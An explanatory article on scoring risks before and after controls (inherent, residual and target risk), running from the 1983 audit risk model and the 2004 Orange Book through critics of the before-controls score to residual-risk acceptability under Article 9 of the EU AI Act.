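# Inherent and residual risk: scoring risks before and after controls

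## How risk registers came to score a risk before and after controls, up to 2004

Inherent risk, or gross risk, is the level of a risk before counting the controls that reduce it. Residual risk, or net risk, is the level that remains with those controls in place. Many organisations record both levels for each risk, and often a third, target risk, which is the level they plan to reach by further action. The practice grew out of financial auditing and had reached general risk management by 2004. Parts of it now appear in rules for artificial intelligence and in AI developers' risk frameworks.

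Organisations usually record these scores in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. Each row lists the scores, the controls, any further action planned and the owner responsible for managing the risk. A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact of a risk. Likelihood is how probable an event is, impact is how much harm it would do, and a score combines the two. *The Orange Book* (2004), a guide to risk management for government bodies by HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, gives high, medium and low as the minimum scale for rating likelihood and impact. A 5×5 matrix is finer, with impact running from insignificant to catastrophic and likelihood from rare to almost certain. There is no standard scale, so each organisation has to choose one that suits it.

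Some controls act mainly on likelihood. If one official orders goods and another authorises the payment, neither can easily buy things for private use at public expense. Others, such as a contract term that lets a department recover an overpayment, act on impact. Few controls remove a risk altogether. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* compares controls to a filter, with inherent risk as the water above and residual risk as the smaller pool that collects below. Someone then has to judge whether the residual risk is within the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Risk acceptance is the decision, by someone with authority, to run the residual risk.

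### The audit risk model

An auditor who approves a company's accounts may be approving accounts that are materially wrong, that is, wrong by enough to matter to a reader. Auditors call this possibility audit risk, and they break it into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) defined the factors in a 1983 standard. Its text survives, with later amendments, as *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to material misstatement, assuming that the company has no related controls. For example, cash is easier to steal than coal, and a complex calculation is wrong more often than a simple one. Control risk is the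 risk that the company's controls will neither prevent such a misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests will also miss it. Inherent risk multiplied by control risk gives the chance that the accounts are wrong before the auditor begins, which is the closest equivalent in auditing to residual risk in a risk register.

Detection risk is the only one of the three that the auditor can change, so the auditor estimates inherent risk and control risk, then calculates how much detection risk is acceptable. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% for one item, rates inherent risk at the maximum of 100%, and expects the company's controls to miss half of all material misstatements. Detection risk can then be no higher than 5% ÷ (100% × 50%), or 10%, and the tests must be thorough enough to achieve that. If inherent risk were 50%, the limit would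 rise to 20% and a smaller sample would be enough.

Leslie (1984) recounts in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* that an earlier AICPA standard had fixed inherent risk at one in the formula, on the ground that the chance of error without controls was difficult and potentially costly to quantify. The 1983 standard made inherent risk a factor, but auditors were to assume the maximum if they expected the estimate to take more effort than it would save in testing.

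Auditors may assess inherent and control risk together. One reason to assess them separately is that they require different evidence. An auditor who wants to credit the company's controls has to test them, whereas a judgement about inherent risk rests on the nature of the item. Leslie, who worked at the accounting firm Clarkson Gordon, compared a financial institution holding billions of dollars in marketable securities with a firm making concrete supports for expressways, each weighing at least two tons. Theft may be equally improbable at both, but for different reasons. The securities would quickly be stolen without vaults and guards, so an auditor needs to know that those controls work. The concrete supports are protected by their weight, so a fence would be a waste of money, and an auditor who treated the lack of one as a risk would do too much testing.

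The judgement also has to be specific to what could go wrong. Leslie pointed out that the ranking of the two firms reverses when the risk is that the accounts value the stock incorrectly, because securities have published prices, while the cost of the supports depends on imported steel, unit conversions and exchange rates.

Multiplying the factors drew criticism early on. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, describe the complaint that multiplication implies the factors are independent, although controls that prevent errors also affect how many errors arise. (Researchers later tested whether auditors can separate the two judgements.) Leslie proposed instead rating inherent risk and preventive controls together, as a "prior probability of error", and treating controls that catch errors afterwards as a separate factor.

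His second objection concerned what the product means. If 75 of 100 sets of accounts contain a material error, and controls and audit tests together miss 3% of those errors, the formula gives an audit risk of 2.25%, since 2.25 of the 100 sets are wrong and pass. But an auditor who has found nothing is looking at one of the 27.25 sets that pass, and about 8.3% of those are wrong. A risk register mostly avoids this problem because its residual score concerns how often harm gets past the controls, but a manager can still make the same mistake by treating a clean record as proof of low risk.

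The division in the 1983 text remains in PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the later US standard, where inherent risk is the first component of the risk of material misstatement.

In the flowcharts of Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (1995), as amended in 1998, users determine the existing controls while analysing a risk, treat the risk if necessary, and then ask whether the residual risk is acceptable. No step calls for scoring the risk without the existing controls. The 1999 edition had a 5×5 matrix in an appendix. According to SHP's *Risk management standard and deliver*, many users copied the matrix without asking whether it fitted their circumstances.

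### The Orange Book and COSO in 2004

In 2001 HM Treasury published *Management of Risk – A Strategic Overview*, a basic introduction that soon became known as the Orange Book. A new edition replaced it in October 2004. By then every government organisation had basic risk management processes, and the Treasury wanted them to concentrate on reviewing and improving those processes. One of the 2004 edition's three principles of risk assessment is to be clear about the difference between inherent and residual risk.

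The Treasury's glossary defines both terms through "exposure", the combination of impact and likelihood that an organisation may experience. Inherent risk is the exposure before any action to manage the risk. Residual risk is the exposure after action, "making the assumption that the action is effective". In the audit model, by contrast, control risk is the chance that controls do not work, and some of it always remains. A residual score under the Treasury's definition assumes that the controls work, so it can look reassuring even where nobody has checked them.

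In paragraph 4.7, HM Treasury gives two reasons for recording inherent risk as well. First, an organisation that does not record it "will not know what its exposure will be if control should fail". Second, recording it can reveal over-control. If the inherent risk is already within the risk appetite, the organisation may not need to spend resources on controlling it, much as Leslie's concrete firm had no need of guards. However, comparing inherent risk with risk appetite identifies surplus controls only where the risk would be tolerable with no controls at all. It cannot show that the fifth control on a very large risk adds nothing to the other four.

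The book's example register is for a traveller who must get from A to B in time for an important meeting. The register has three rows, shown here with impact before likelihood.

| Risk | Inherent | Controls in place | Residual | Action planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a train makes the traveller late | High, high | Catch the train before the one actually needed | High, low | None |
| Severe weather stops the train | High, low | Cannot control | High, low | Install telephone conferencing as a contingency, by August |
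| Engineering works delay the train | High, medium | Check for works; arrange flexibility with the people at the meeting | Medium, low | None |

In the first row, the control changes only the likelihood. An earlier train makes missing the meeting much less likely, but missing it would be just as bad. The weather row has the same scores before and after because it has no control. The engineering works row has two controls. Plausibly, checking in advance makes a surprise delay less likely, and a flexible meeting time makes a delay less harmful.

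The first two rows also support the Treasury's case better than the paragraph does. Both risks end with high impact and low likelihood, so a register of residual scores alone would show them as equal. The inherent scores show that the first risk is low in likelihood only because the traveller keeps catching the earlier train. If the traveller stops doing so, the likelihood returns to high, whereas the likelihood of bad weather does not depend on what the traveller does.

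The "target date" column in the original table gives the deadline for the planned action, which is August for the telephone link. The table has no target-risk score, so it gives no estimate of how far the telephone link would lower the impact of a cancelled train.

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), an American body made up of five accounting and auditing associations, including the AICPA, had published very similar definitions a month before the Treasury. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) defines inherent risk as the risk in the absence of any action management might take to alter its likelihood or impact, and residual risk as what remains after management's response. Managers assess inherent risk first, choose a response, and then assess residual risk. COSO described this as viewing risk through a "sharper lens" than its older internal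 control framework.

COSO wrote that accepting a risk without acting on it suggests that the inherent risk is already within tolerance. The Treasury, by contrast, allowed that an organisation may have to accept a risk that exceeds its tolerance, because it can do little about the risk or because acting would cost too much relative to the benefit.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a town council holds a file of residents' bank details, and the risk is that an outsider copies it. On a 5×5 matrix, the council rates the impact at 5, since the harm is the same however the outsider gets in. It rates the likelihood at 4 without controls, 2 with passwords and restricted access, and 1 with the second login step it plans to add. Multiplying impact by likelihood, a common convention, gives an inherent score of 20, a residual score of 10 and a target score of 5.

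The inherent score of 20 helps the council judge how important its existing controls are. Because the risk would sit near the top of the scale without them, the council has good reason to test the passwords and access rights regularly and should not drop them as over-control. The residual score of 10 is the one to compare with the risk appetite. If the council will tolerate no more than 5 for this kind of harm, it must act, or someone with authority must accept the higher risk for the time being. The target score of 5 shows how much further the council needs to reduce the risk. Under Digital.govt.nz's *ICT Risk Management Guidance*, later New Zealand government advice that uses all three scores, the risk owner must draw up an improvement plan with actions, names and due dates if the residual rating is above the target. The target need not be low, since it also depends on cost and on the opportunities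 that come with the risk. The council's residual score remains 10 until the second login step is working.

These numbers are ranks, so a fall from 20 to 10 does not mean that the risk has halved. Frequencies, however, can be multiplied and divided. Suppose a finance office receives 10 forged invoices a year and would pay all of them without controls. Its two controls are a program that compares invoices with orders and a clerk who reads the invoices. Each misses 10% of forgeries when tested alone.

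| Situation | Calculation | Forgeries paid per year |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10 | 10 |
| Both working, misses independent | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both working, clerk misses half of what the program lets through | 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One control out of service | 10 × 0.1 | 1 |

Over ten years, the office receives 100 forgeries. The program misses 10 of them, and the clerk would also miss 10 if shown all 100. If the misses are independent, only one forgery gets past both, and the office pays it. But a forger skilled enough to fool the program may well fool the clerk too, particularly if both rely on the same list of suppliers. If five forgeries get past both, the office pays five, and the residual risk is five times higher. Separate tests of the two controls would not reveal this, because each control would still have a 10% miss rate.

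Multiplying the rates is still correct in both cases if the second rate covers only forgeries that passed the first control. The AICPA's companion standard on audit sampling, which the PCAOB also publishes, defines each of its later factors this way, as the chance of missing a misstatement that the earlier checks have missed. But the same appendix calls the factors "independent risks", which may lead users to put in rates from separate tests.

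The last row of the table bears on the Treasury's first reason for recording inherent risk. If the clerk's post falls vacant, the office pays one forgery a year, which is ten times the residual figure under independence and a tenth of the inherent one. If the clerk is away for only a tenth of the year, the expected figure rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The inherent score of 10 gives the exposure only if both controls stop at once. A register with one column for the score before controls and one for the score after them has no entry for the failure of one control while the other keeps working.

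## Objections to the before-controls score, and how official guidance changed, 2000 to 2026

Some risk professionals object to the inherent score, and Carl Gibson is one of its harshest critics. Walter Ehrlich summarises and endorses Gibson's 2023 paper, *The nonsense of inherent risk*, in *Inherent Risk*, an article for the Institute of Risk Management South Africa (IRMSA). Gibson holds that the term is more than a century old, that risk managers now use it in a sense quite different from the original, and that scoring risks this way may do more harm than good. He blames "risk illiteracy" among risk professionals and senior decision-makers. That might explain why a bad practice survives, but showing that the practice is bad requires more specific objections.

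### Which controls to imagine away

To score inherent risk, a rater must imagine the organisation without its controls, which is hard to define. Richard Archer, a consultant at the advisory and certification firm DNV, asks whether "no controls" means no checks on recruitment, no management supervision or no front door. He also asks whether someone rating fire risk should assume there is no fire brigade. Ray Butler, a former risk management adviser at Britain's Highways Agency, told Archer that people take some controls so much for granted that they struggle to imagine life without them. Raters who imagine different controls removed will give different scores. If they all remove every control, nearly every risk scores high, and the ranking no longer helps set priorities.

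David Tattam met this problem in workshops on building security. Answers varied because participants had little experience of a building without controls and were unsure whether to remove only the guards and cameras or the doors and walls as well. In *Inherent Risk*, an article for Protecht, the risk management company he co-founded, he recommends listing the controls first and then asking how large the risk would be without them. He counts something as a control only if it is a specific action that the organisation takes to reduce the risk, so he removes the guards and cameras but keeps the doors and windows as "base-line" controls.

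This makes the question answerable, but the score now depends on which controls are listed. If one office lists its door locks and another treats them as part of the building, the first may report a higher inherent risk for identical premises. Raters can compare their scores only if they agree on what to list.

In reply, Ehrlich assumes only that the main controls fail, and calls the result gross risk. This also answers another of Archer's complaints, that it is "heroic" to assume every control fails at once. Several controls on one risk sometimes fail together, but Archer thinks it would defy probability for all the controls across an organisation to fail together. Under Ehrlich's approach, someone still has to decide which controls are the main ones, but most people can picture a broken alarm more easily than an office with no rules or supervision.

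David Clayton, head of corporate risk management at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, instead asks people to score residual risk first, because it describes the situation they know. They then say how much worse things would be if the controls stopped working. Clayton expects this order to produce more accurate scores, though he is speaking from experience and cites no test. Archer points out that some risk managers use the inherent score and the list of controls to check whether the residual score is plausible, and that they lose this check if the residual score comes first.

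None of these remedies works well for deliberate harm. The likelihood of fraud depends on whether someone is dishonest, how skilled they are, and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Protecht considers only the last of these reasonably easy to estimate. A rater can at best estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed. The resulting fraud score cannot be compared with a flood score, because the flood score also includes the chance that the flood happens.

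### Evidence from auditors

Auditors have had a written definition of inherent risk since 1983, so their practice is some evidence of how well people with training can leave controls out of a risk assessment.

Messier and Austen, who described the complaint about multiplying the audit factors, also asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess inherent risk and control risk in eight cases. Some risk factors in the cases affected the whole company, and others affected only part of the accounts. Both kinds influenced both assessments, and auditors who rated inherent risk higher tended to rate control risk higher too. They evidently did not treat the two risks as independent, but this was not necessarily a mistake. They may know from experience that companies with error-prone accounts often have weak controls, and Messier and Austen found their results consistent with auditors using such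 knowledge. The association comes from a single case setting, so it may not hold elsewhere.

In *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?*, Miller, Cipriano and Ramsay (2012) studied the question more directly by surveying and interviewing practising auditors. They reasoned that if an auditor has assumed no controls, later information about controls can only lower the assessed risk, so an auditor who raises the assessment after discovering a defective control must have been counting on that control. They found that auditors appear to presume some working controls and may raise their assessments when they find deficiencies.

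An auditor may credit the same control twice. Suppose the inherent risk of an item is 80%, but the auditor rates it at 60% because of a control that companies of this kind normally have. The auditor then credits that control again by setting control risk at 50%. This makes the estimated chance that the item is wrong 30% instead of 40%. If the acceptable audit risk is 5%, the limit on detection risk rises from 12.5% to about 16.7%, so the auditor does too little testing. Miller and colleagues suggest that the standards' instruction to combine inherent and control risk into one assessment may have encouraged this mistake. However, their sample was small and they looked at only a few risk factors.

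Some auditors do not assess inherent risk separately from control risk. Shailer, Wade and colleagues (1998), in *Inherent risk and indicative factors*, studied the views of senior auditors at large firms in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland. A third of them assessed the two risks jointly, and the distinction between the factors for each was somewhat blurred. Most assessments were qualitative, and the city made no apparent difference. Auditing standards allow joint assessment, but it leaves no before-controls score to report.

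None of these researchers studied risk registers, and none of the findings shows how far two people disagree about the same risk, which is Archer's concern. But the evidence does suggest that people scoring inherent risk assume some controls are in place without noticing, even when they have professional training and a written definition. Staff filling in a register often have neither, so they probably do it at least as much. An auditor's mistake about inherent risk changes, through the formula, how much testing the auditor does. In a register where people score residual risk directly, the mistake doesn't affect the residual score, but it makes the inherent score too low, so the organisation looks less dependent on its controls than it is.

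### What a fall in the score shows

Registers usually show the inherent score next to a lower residual score. The residual score is lower only because the assessors believe the controls work, so the difference cannot be evidence that they do. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy* gives the example of a council official who might take bribes when approving development applications. The assessors imagine a time before any controls existed and rate the risk as high. They then list the present controls, lower the likelihood to "unlikely", usually without any evidence, and arrive at a medium risk. They conclude that the controls are effective, which they had already assumed when they lowered the likelihood. When Paladin Risk asks workshop participants how they know that a control works, they usually answer that nothing has happened, which may just be luck.

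In IRMSA's article, Ehrlich thinks that some organisations use the fall in score to show the value of risk management, and that it lets executives congratulate themselves on a reduction they may not have achieved.

Clayton gives the best reply, which is to treat a large fall in the score as a warning. It means the organisation depends heavily on its controls, so managers need assurance about them. They should find out whether the controls are the right ones, whether they work, whether staff follow them, and whether they cost too much for what they achieve. In the bribery example, the fall from high to medium would be a reason to examine how officials approve applications. Paladin Risk wants much the same work done, with an owner, performance measures and a schedule of reviews for each control. But it would still abolish the inherent score and keep only a current level, backed by evidence,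 and a target level.

Archer doubts that inherent scores lead auditors to the right controls. If auditors concentrate on risks with high inherent scores, they will check every control on those risks, including the unimportant ones. He would rather identify key controls by asking, for each control, whether the residual risk would become high without it. Suppose a warehouse has a high inherent risk of fire and relies on sprinklers, a no-smoking rule and safety posters. If only the loss of the sprinklers would make the risk high again, auditors should test the sprinklers first. This method also covers the failure of a single control, which a register with two scores leaves out, as the example of the forged invoices showed.

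However, Archer's test can miss controls that back each other up. If the warehouse has two fire alarms, losing either one may make little difference, so neither counts as key. Yet a single power cut could silence both. The inherent score would at least show that the risk is serious when the protection fails. Protecht uses the inherent score to choose which risks deserve a detailed worst-case scenario and a place in reports to the board. The two methods therefore work reasonably well together, with the inherent score used to choose which risks to examine and Archer's question used to choose which controls to test.

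### Subtracting ranks

Some organisations go further and subtract the residual score from the inherent score to measure how much their controls achieve. The trouble is that these ratings are only ranks, or an ordinal scale, and the steps between them can differ greatly in size. Suppose an organisation defines its likelihood ratings like this:

| Likelihood rating | Expected events per year |
|---|---|
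| 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.001 |

Controls on late deliveries reduce the likelihood score from 5 to 4, while controls on power cuts reduce it from 3 to 1. The delivery controls prevent nine events a year and the power-cut controls prevent about 0.1. If one event of either kind does the same harm, the delivery controls prevent roughly 90 times as much harm. Subtracting the scores makes the power-cut controls look twice as useful, because it gives them two points and the delivery controls one.

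An organisation can still use the inherent score without subtracting scores that only rank risks. It can report that a risk is high before controls and medium after them, and compare the residual level with its risk appetite, since both steps use only the order of the levels. HM Treasury's 2004 register for the traveller did not subtract scores. An organisation with good data on frequencies can subtract those instead.

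On a scale like the one above, where every step is a factor of ten, differences between ratings measure proportions. The delivery controls prevent 90% of events and the power-cut controls prevent 99%. But a scale that runs from "rare" to "almost certain" has no fixed steps unless somebody defines them.

This objection applies equally to subtracting a target score from a residual score and to multiplying two ratings. Ehrlich wants risk managers to stop writing "likelihood × consequence = inherent risk", but his replacement, "likelihood × consequence = level of risk", keeps the multiplication.

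### Different meanings for the same words

Ehrlich calls COSO's definition of inherent risk, the risk in the absence of any action by management, "simply wrong". He would reserve "inherent" for a risk that is a permanent part of something's nature. Dynamite, for example, can always explode, though safe storage affects where and when it does. Under this definition nobody can reduce an inherent risk, so it makes no sense to score one and then lower the score to account for controls.

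He then divides the level of risk into three, with names that clash with those in many registers:

| Situation | Usual name in a register | Ehrlich's name |
|---|---|---|
| The main controls fail | Inherent or gross risk, though usually with every control removed | Gross risk |
| Existing controls work | Residual or net risk | Net risk |
| Existing and new controls work | Target risk | Residual risk |

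The clash between definitions could lead to a bad decision. The town council in the earlier example had a score of 10 with its existing controls and expected to reach 5 after adding a second login step. In Ehrlich's terms, the residual risk is 5. A councillor who knew only the more common meaning would think the risk was already within the limit of 5, before the second login step was working. Paladin Risk's wording could cause the same confusion, because it labels the level after further treatment "Target/Residual".

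Ehrlich himself defines gross risk as the level if the main controls fail, but later recommends the same name for the level "with all controls removed".

An organisation can solve most of the confusion over names by defining its terms at the top of the register or by using plainer ones. A risk manager at a large food company told Archer that his firm uses "current risk ranking". Confusion over names is not a reason to drop the before-controls score, unlike the difficulty of imagining an organisation without controls.

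### The British and international standards

Archer reports that many private companies have decided the inherent score is not worth the time. He argues that an organisation that will score each risk only twice should normally keep the residual score, because it shows the risk the organisation actually faces. The other score can then be either inherent or target risk. He considers the target score crucial in projects, because few controls may exist at the start and the current risk is often unacceptable. BS 31100, a British risk management standard that was new when Archer wrote, defined inherent risk but said only that risk analysis "may" take it into account.

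The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) left the term "inherent risk" out of ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management. ISO began work on the standard in 2005, using the 2004 Australian and New Zealand standard as a first draft. Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand adopted the finished text in 2009 and described its risk management process as identical to the one in their own standard. Protecht notes that the 2009 text does not refer to inherent risk. The 2018 second edition defines eight terms, including "risk", "likelihood" and "control", but not inherent or residual risk. ISO listed the 2018 edition for revision in October 2024.

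ISO's separate vocabulary, ISO 31073 (2022), defines residual risk as the risk "remaining after risk treatment", a definition it takes from ISO Guide 73 (2009). It has no entry for inherent risk. According to Ehrlich, ISO 31000 does not define inherent risk because the experts on the responsible committee could not agree on a definition. If so, the omission does not mean that ISO rejected scoring risks before controls.

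ISO defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, and treatment as any process that modifies risk. These definitions do not settle the argument over words either. If existing controls count as past treatment, residual risk is the present level, as in most registers. If only the next round of improvements counts as treatment, residual risk is the level after those improvements, which is how Ehrlich uses the term.

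Two other entries in the ISO vocabulary are relevant to the objections. In one, ISO defines vulnerability as the intrinsic properties that make something susceptible to a source of risk, which is close to Ehrlich's sense of "inherent" and to the auditor's idea that cash is easier to steal than coal. In the other, ISO warns that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect.

### The Orange Book since 2020

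In 2020 HM Treasury replaced the 2004 Orange Book, which had given two reasons for recording inherent risk. The new edition defines neither inherent nor residual risk. It tells organisations to consider "the effectiveness of existing internal control" when they analyse a risk. After adding any further controls, they should then decide whether the "remaining risk" is acceptable and, if not, reconsider their options. The UK Government's current version, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, last updated in June 2025, uses the same wording.

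The Treasury did not explain the change in the 2020 edition of the Orange Book. It may have been made partly because that edition sets out principles and leaves procedures to each organisation. A department can still score inherent risk, but the Orange Book no longer gives a reason for doing so.

Other instructions still serve some of the old purpose. The book tells organisations to rate a risk's consequences by the worst credible scenario, which keeps severe outcomes in view without asking anyone to imagine having no controls. It also warns that even carefully designed controls may not produce the intended results and can create new risks. This is more cautious than the 2004 definition of residual risk, which assumed that controls work.

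The older terms soon returned in a supplementary guide, the Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), which told organisations to specify whether their risk appetite statements apply to inherent or residual risk. An organisation that wants to avoid inherent risk will probably have to avoid any decision with an uncertain outcome, whereas one that limits residual risk can take such decisions if it has assurance that controls will keep the risk within the limit.

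One of the note's example scales switches from inherent to residual risk between levels. A "minimalist" organisation prefers options with low inherent risk, while a "cautious" one, the next level up, prefers options with low residual risk. Radiotherapy is dangerous without controls and much safer with them, so it would fail the minimalist test but could pass the cautious one, even if both organisations were prepared to accept the same amount of harm to patients. Anyone using this scale needs to know what "inherent" means, but the Orange Book, which the note was meant to support, had stopped defining the term a year earlier.

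The note also split risk appetite into two positions. The optimal position is the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate, and the tolerable position is the level at which it is willing to operate. A council with an optimal score of 5 and a tolerable score of 10 could carry a residual score of 10 for a while, but would still have a reason to reduce it.

The Government Finance Function observed that most organisations already set a "target" risk assessment, but warned that it may not match the optimal position. An aspirational target with no funded plan may already be the optimal position. A target based only on what is currently achievable may be higher or lower than that position. If it is lower, the organisation is planning more control than it needs, and can stop some of the improvements and spend the money elsewhere. The Treasury raised the same concern about over-control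 in 2004, but the comparison is now between target risk and appetite, so nobody has to estimate the risk without controls.

On 18 November 2026 the Government Finance Function deleted the note from GOV.UK, along with guides on risk reporting, portfolio risk, and skills and capabilities. It said the four documents were out of date, linked to superseded guidance, and no longer fully reflected the thinking and practice of the government's Risk Centre of Excellence. It did not mention inherent risk, so the deletion is not evidence that the government has rejected the before-controls score. Further guidance on applying the Orange Book is on an internal government site, open to most public sector employees but not to the general public.

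## Acceptable residual risk in the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to 2026

HM Treasury dropped the terms "inherent risk" and "residual risk" from the Orange Book in 2020. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence that used the term "residual risk". The resulting AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes acceptable residual risk a condition of selling certain AI systems in the European Union. Article 9, which sets this condition, does not mention inherent risk.

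### What Article 9 requires

The duty falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It applies only to high-risk systems. Some are products such as medical devices, or safety components of products, that need outside certification under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. General-purpose AI models have separate rules and a Code of Practice.

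The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, adds any risks that appear in data collected after the sale, and adopts measures against the risks it has identified. It must regularly review and update this work.

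Paragraph 5 requires those measures to leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard (a potential source of harm) and for the system overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information, and training where appropriate, to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The provider therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual to deal with a fault it could have designed out.

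The 2004 Orange Book let organisations accept some risks above their tolerance, but Article 9 has no such exception. A provider that cannot reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level cannot meet paragraph 5, and Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* concludes that it should not deploy the system.

Providers do not have to comply with Article 9 yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For Annex I products it is 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian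 central bank. The Commission labels amended passages in its consolidated text, and Article 9 has none, so the duty itself has not changed since 2024.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act covers a system on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

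### How the wording changed

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the Commission's proposal with the amendments from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The table shows the proposal, Parliament's version and the final text.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
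| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Test for residual risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

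The first change limits how hard a provider has to search for risks. The second limits the design duty to what is "technically feasible", but that phrase does not address cost.

Two smaller changes also affect the duty. The proposal covered "any" residual risk from each hazard, while the Act covers "the relevant" residual risk and does not define which risks are relevant. The proposal also required providers to communicate the residual risks to the user, so a buyer would have learned which risks the provider had accepted and could have disagreed. The Act replaces that requirement with a reference to the information that Article 13 already requires for deployers.

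Paragraph 3, which came from the Council, limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it would remove any other risk from the provider's assessment, however serious, and make the overall residual risk look lower than it is. The traveller in the Treasury's example, by contrast, kept severe weather in the register even though nothing could control it. In practice the understatement may be small, since telling deployers about a risk usually reduces it at least a little.

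### The dispute over "acceptable"

Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the phrase "as far as possible" was unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard, and the phrase sets no limit. European medical device law uses the same phrase, but defines it so that manufacturers need not reduce a risk further when the loss of usefulness would outweigh the reduction in risk. The AI Act proposal left that definition out.

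The history of medical device regulation also suggested how companies might respond. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider cost. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices said they were unsure how far manufacturers had to reduce risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. This is reasonable evidence that a very strict rule can make cost-benefit decisions less visible, but it doesn't show whether patients were less safe.

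Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness like the one in negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on usefulness. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would make roads safer but cars nearly useless. Under the same test, if a system does little good, its risk may be unacceptable even after every feasible reduction. As a compromise, they suggested "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard from safety regulation under which a company can refuse a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

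They recognised that this leaves difficult value judgements to technologists whose employers have a commercial interest in lower costs. They therefore wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say. But they thought the stricter wording would not avoid the problem, because providers would look to the "state of the art" to decide when to stop reducing risk, and large technology companies would do much to define it. In early 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, for what they considered purely commercial reasons.

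The final text goes about halfway towards what they wanted. It drops "as far as possible" and uses the word "reasonably" to limit which risks count. Paragraph 4 also requires "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. A provider can therefore argue that it need not take a very expensive precaution against a small risk. It would be harder to argue that a system's benefits make a large residual risk acceptable, because the legislators left out Parliament's proposed clause on weighing benefits. They also left Parliament's clause on involving experts and outside stakeholders out of the article.

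Teichmann interprets the final text as requiring ALARP, so that a provider must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This gives providers a usable stopping point and is close to the compromise that Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested. However, neither "reasonably practicable" nor "grossly disproportionate" appears in Article 9, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter authoritatively.

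### Who judges, and by what standard

Paragraph 5 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider will make that judgement first, and public authorities can check it afterwards. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

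A European standard was supposed to provide more detail. A provider that follows a standard written for the Act and approved by the Commission can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, published a draft, *AI Risk Management*, in May 2026. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, with separate procedures for individual residual risks and overall residual risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Fraser and Bello y Villarino had worried that standards bodies would make political choices about fundamental rights without the legitimacy to do so. The draft mostly avoids this by leaving those choices to providers, who have no more legitimacy than the standards bodies and a greater financial interest.

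The people at risk are also different from those in most registers. An organisation usually compares residual risk with its own appetite, because much of the harm would fall on itself. The draft standard concerns harm to other people's health, safety and rights, and CEN and CENELEC exclude risks faced by organisations from its scope. A provider's willingness to run a risk is therefore poor evidence that the risk is acceptable. (Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention a proposal by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett to extend the duty to organisational risk management, but Article 9 contains no such extension.)

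The standard is still a draft, and its German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final vote after a positive consultation result and dealing with comments in the next version. If they do this here, they will not address requests for firmer limits on acceptable risk until the second edition.

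### Does the Act use inherent risk?

Article 9 does not require an inherent score. The provider estimates risks before it adopts measures, but for the system as it then stands, including any safeguards already in the design. When the provider repeats the process, the starting level includes the measures from the previous round. The draft standard places one evaluation before risk control and another after it, so a provider may end up with two scores. The first would still be a current level, like the one in the newer Orange Book, and not a level with every control removed.

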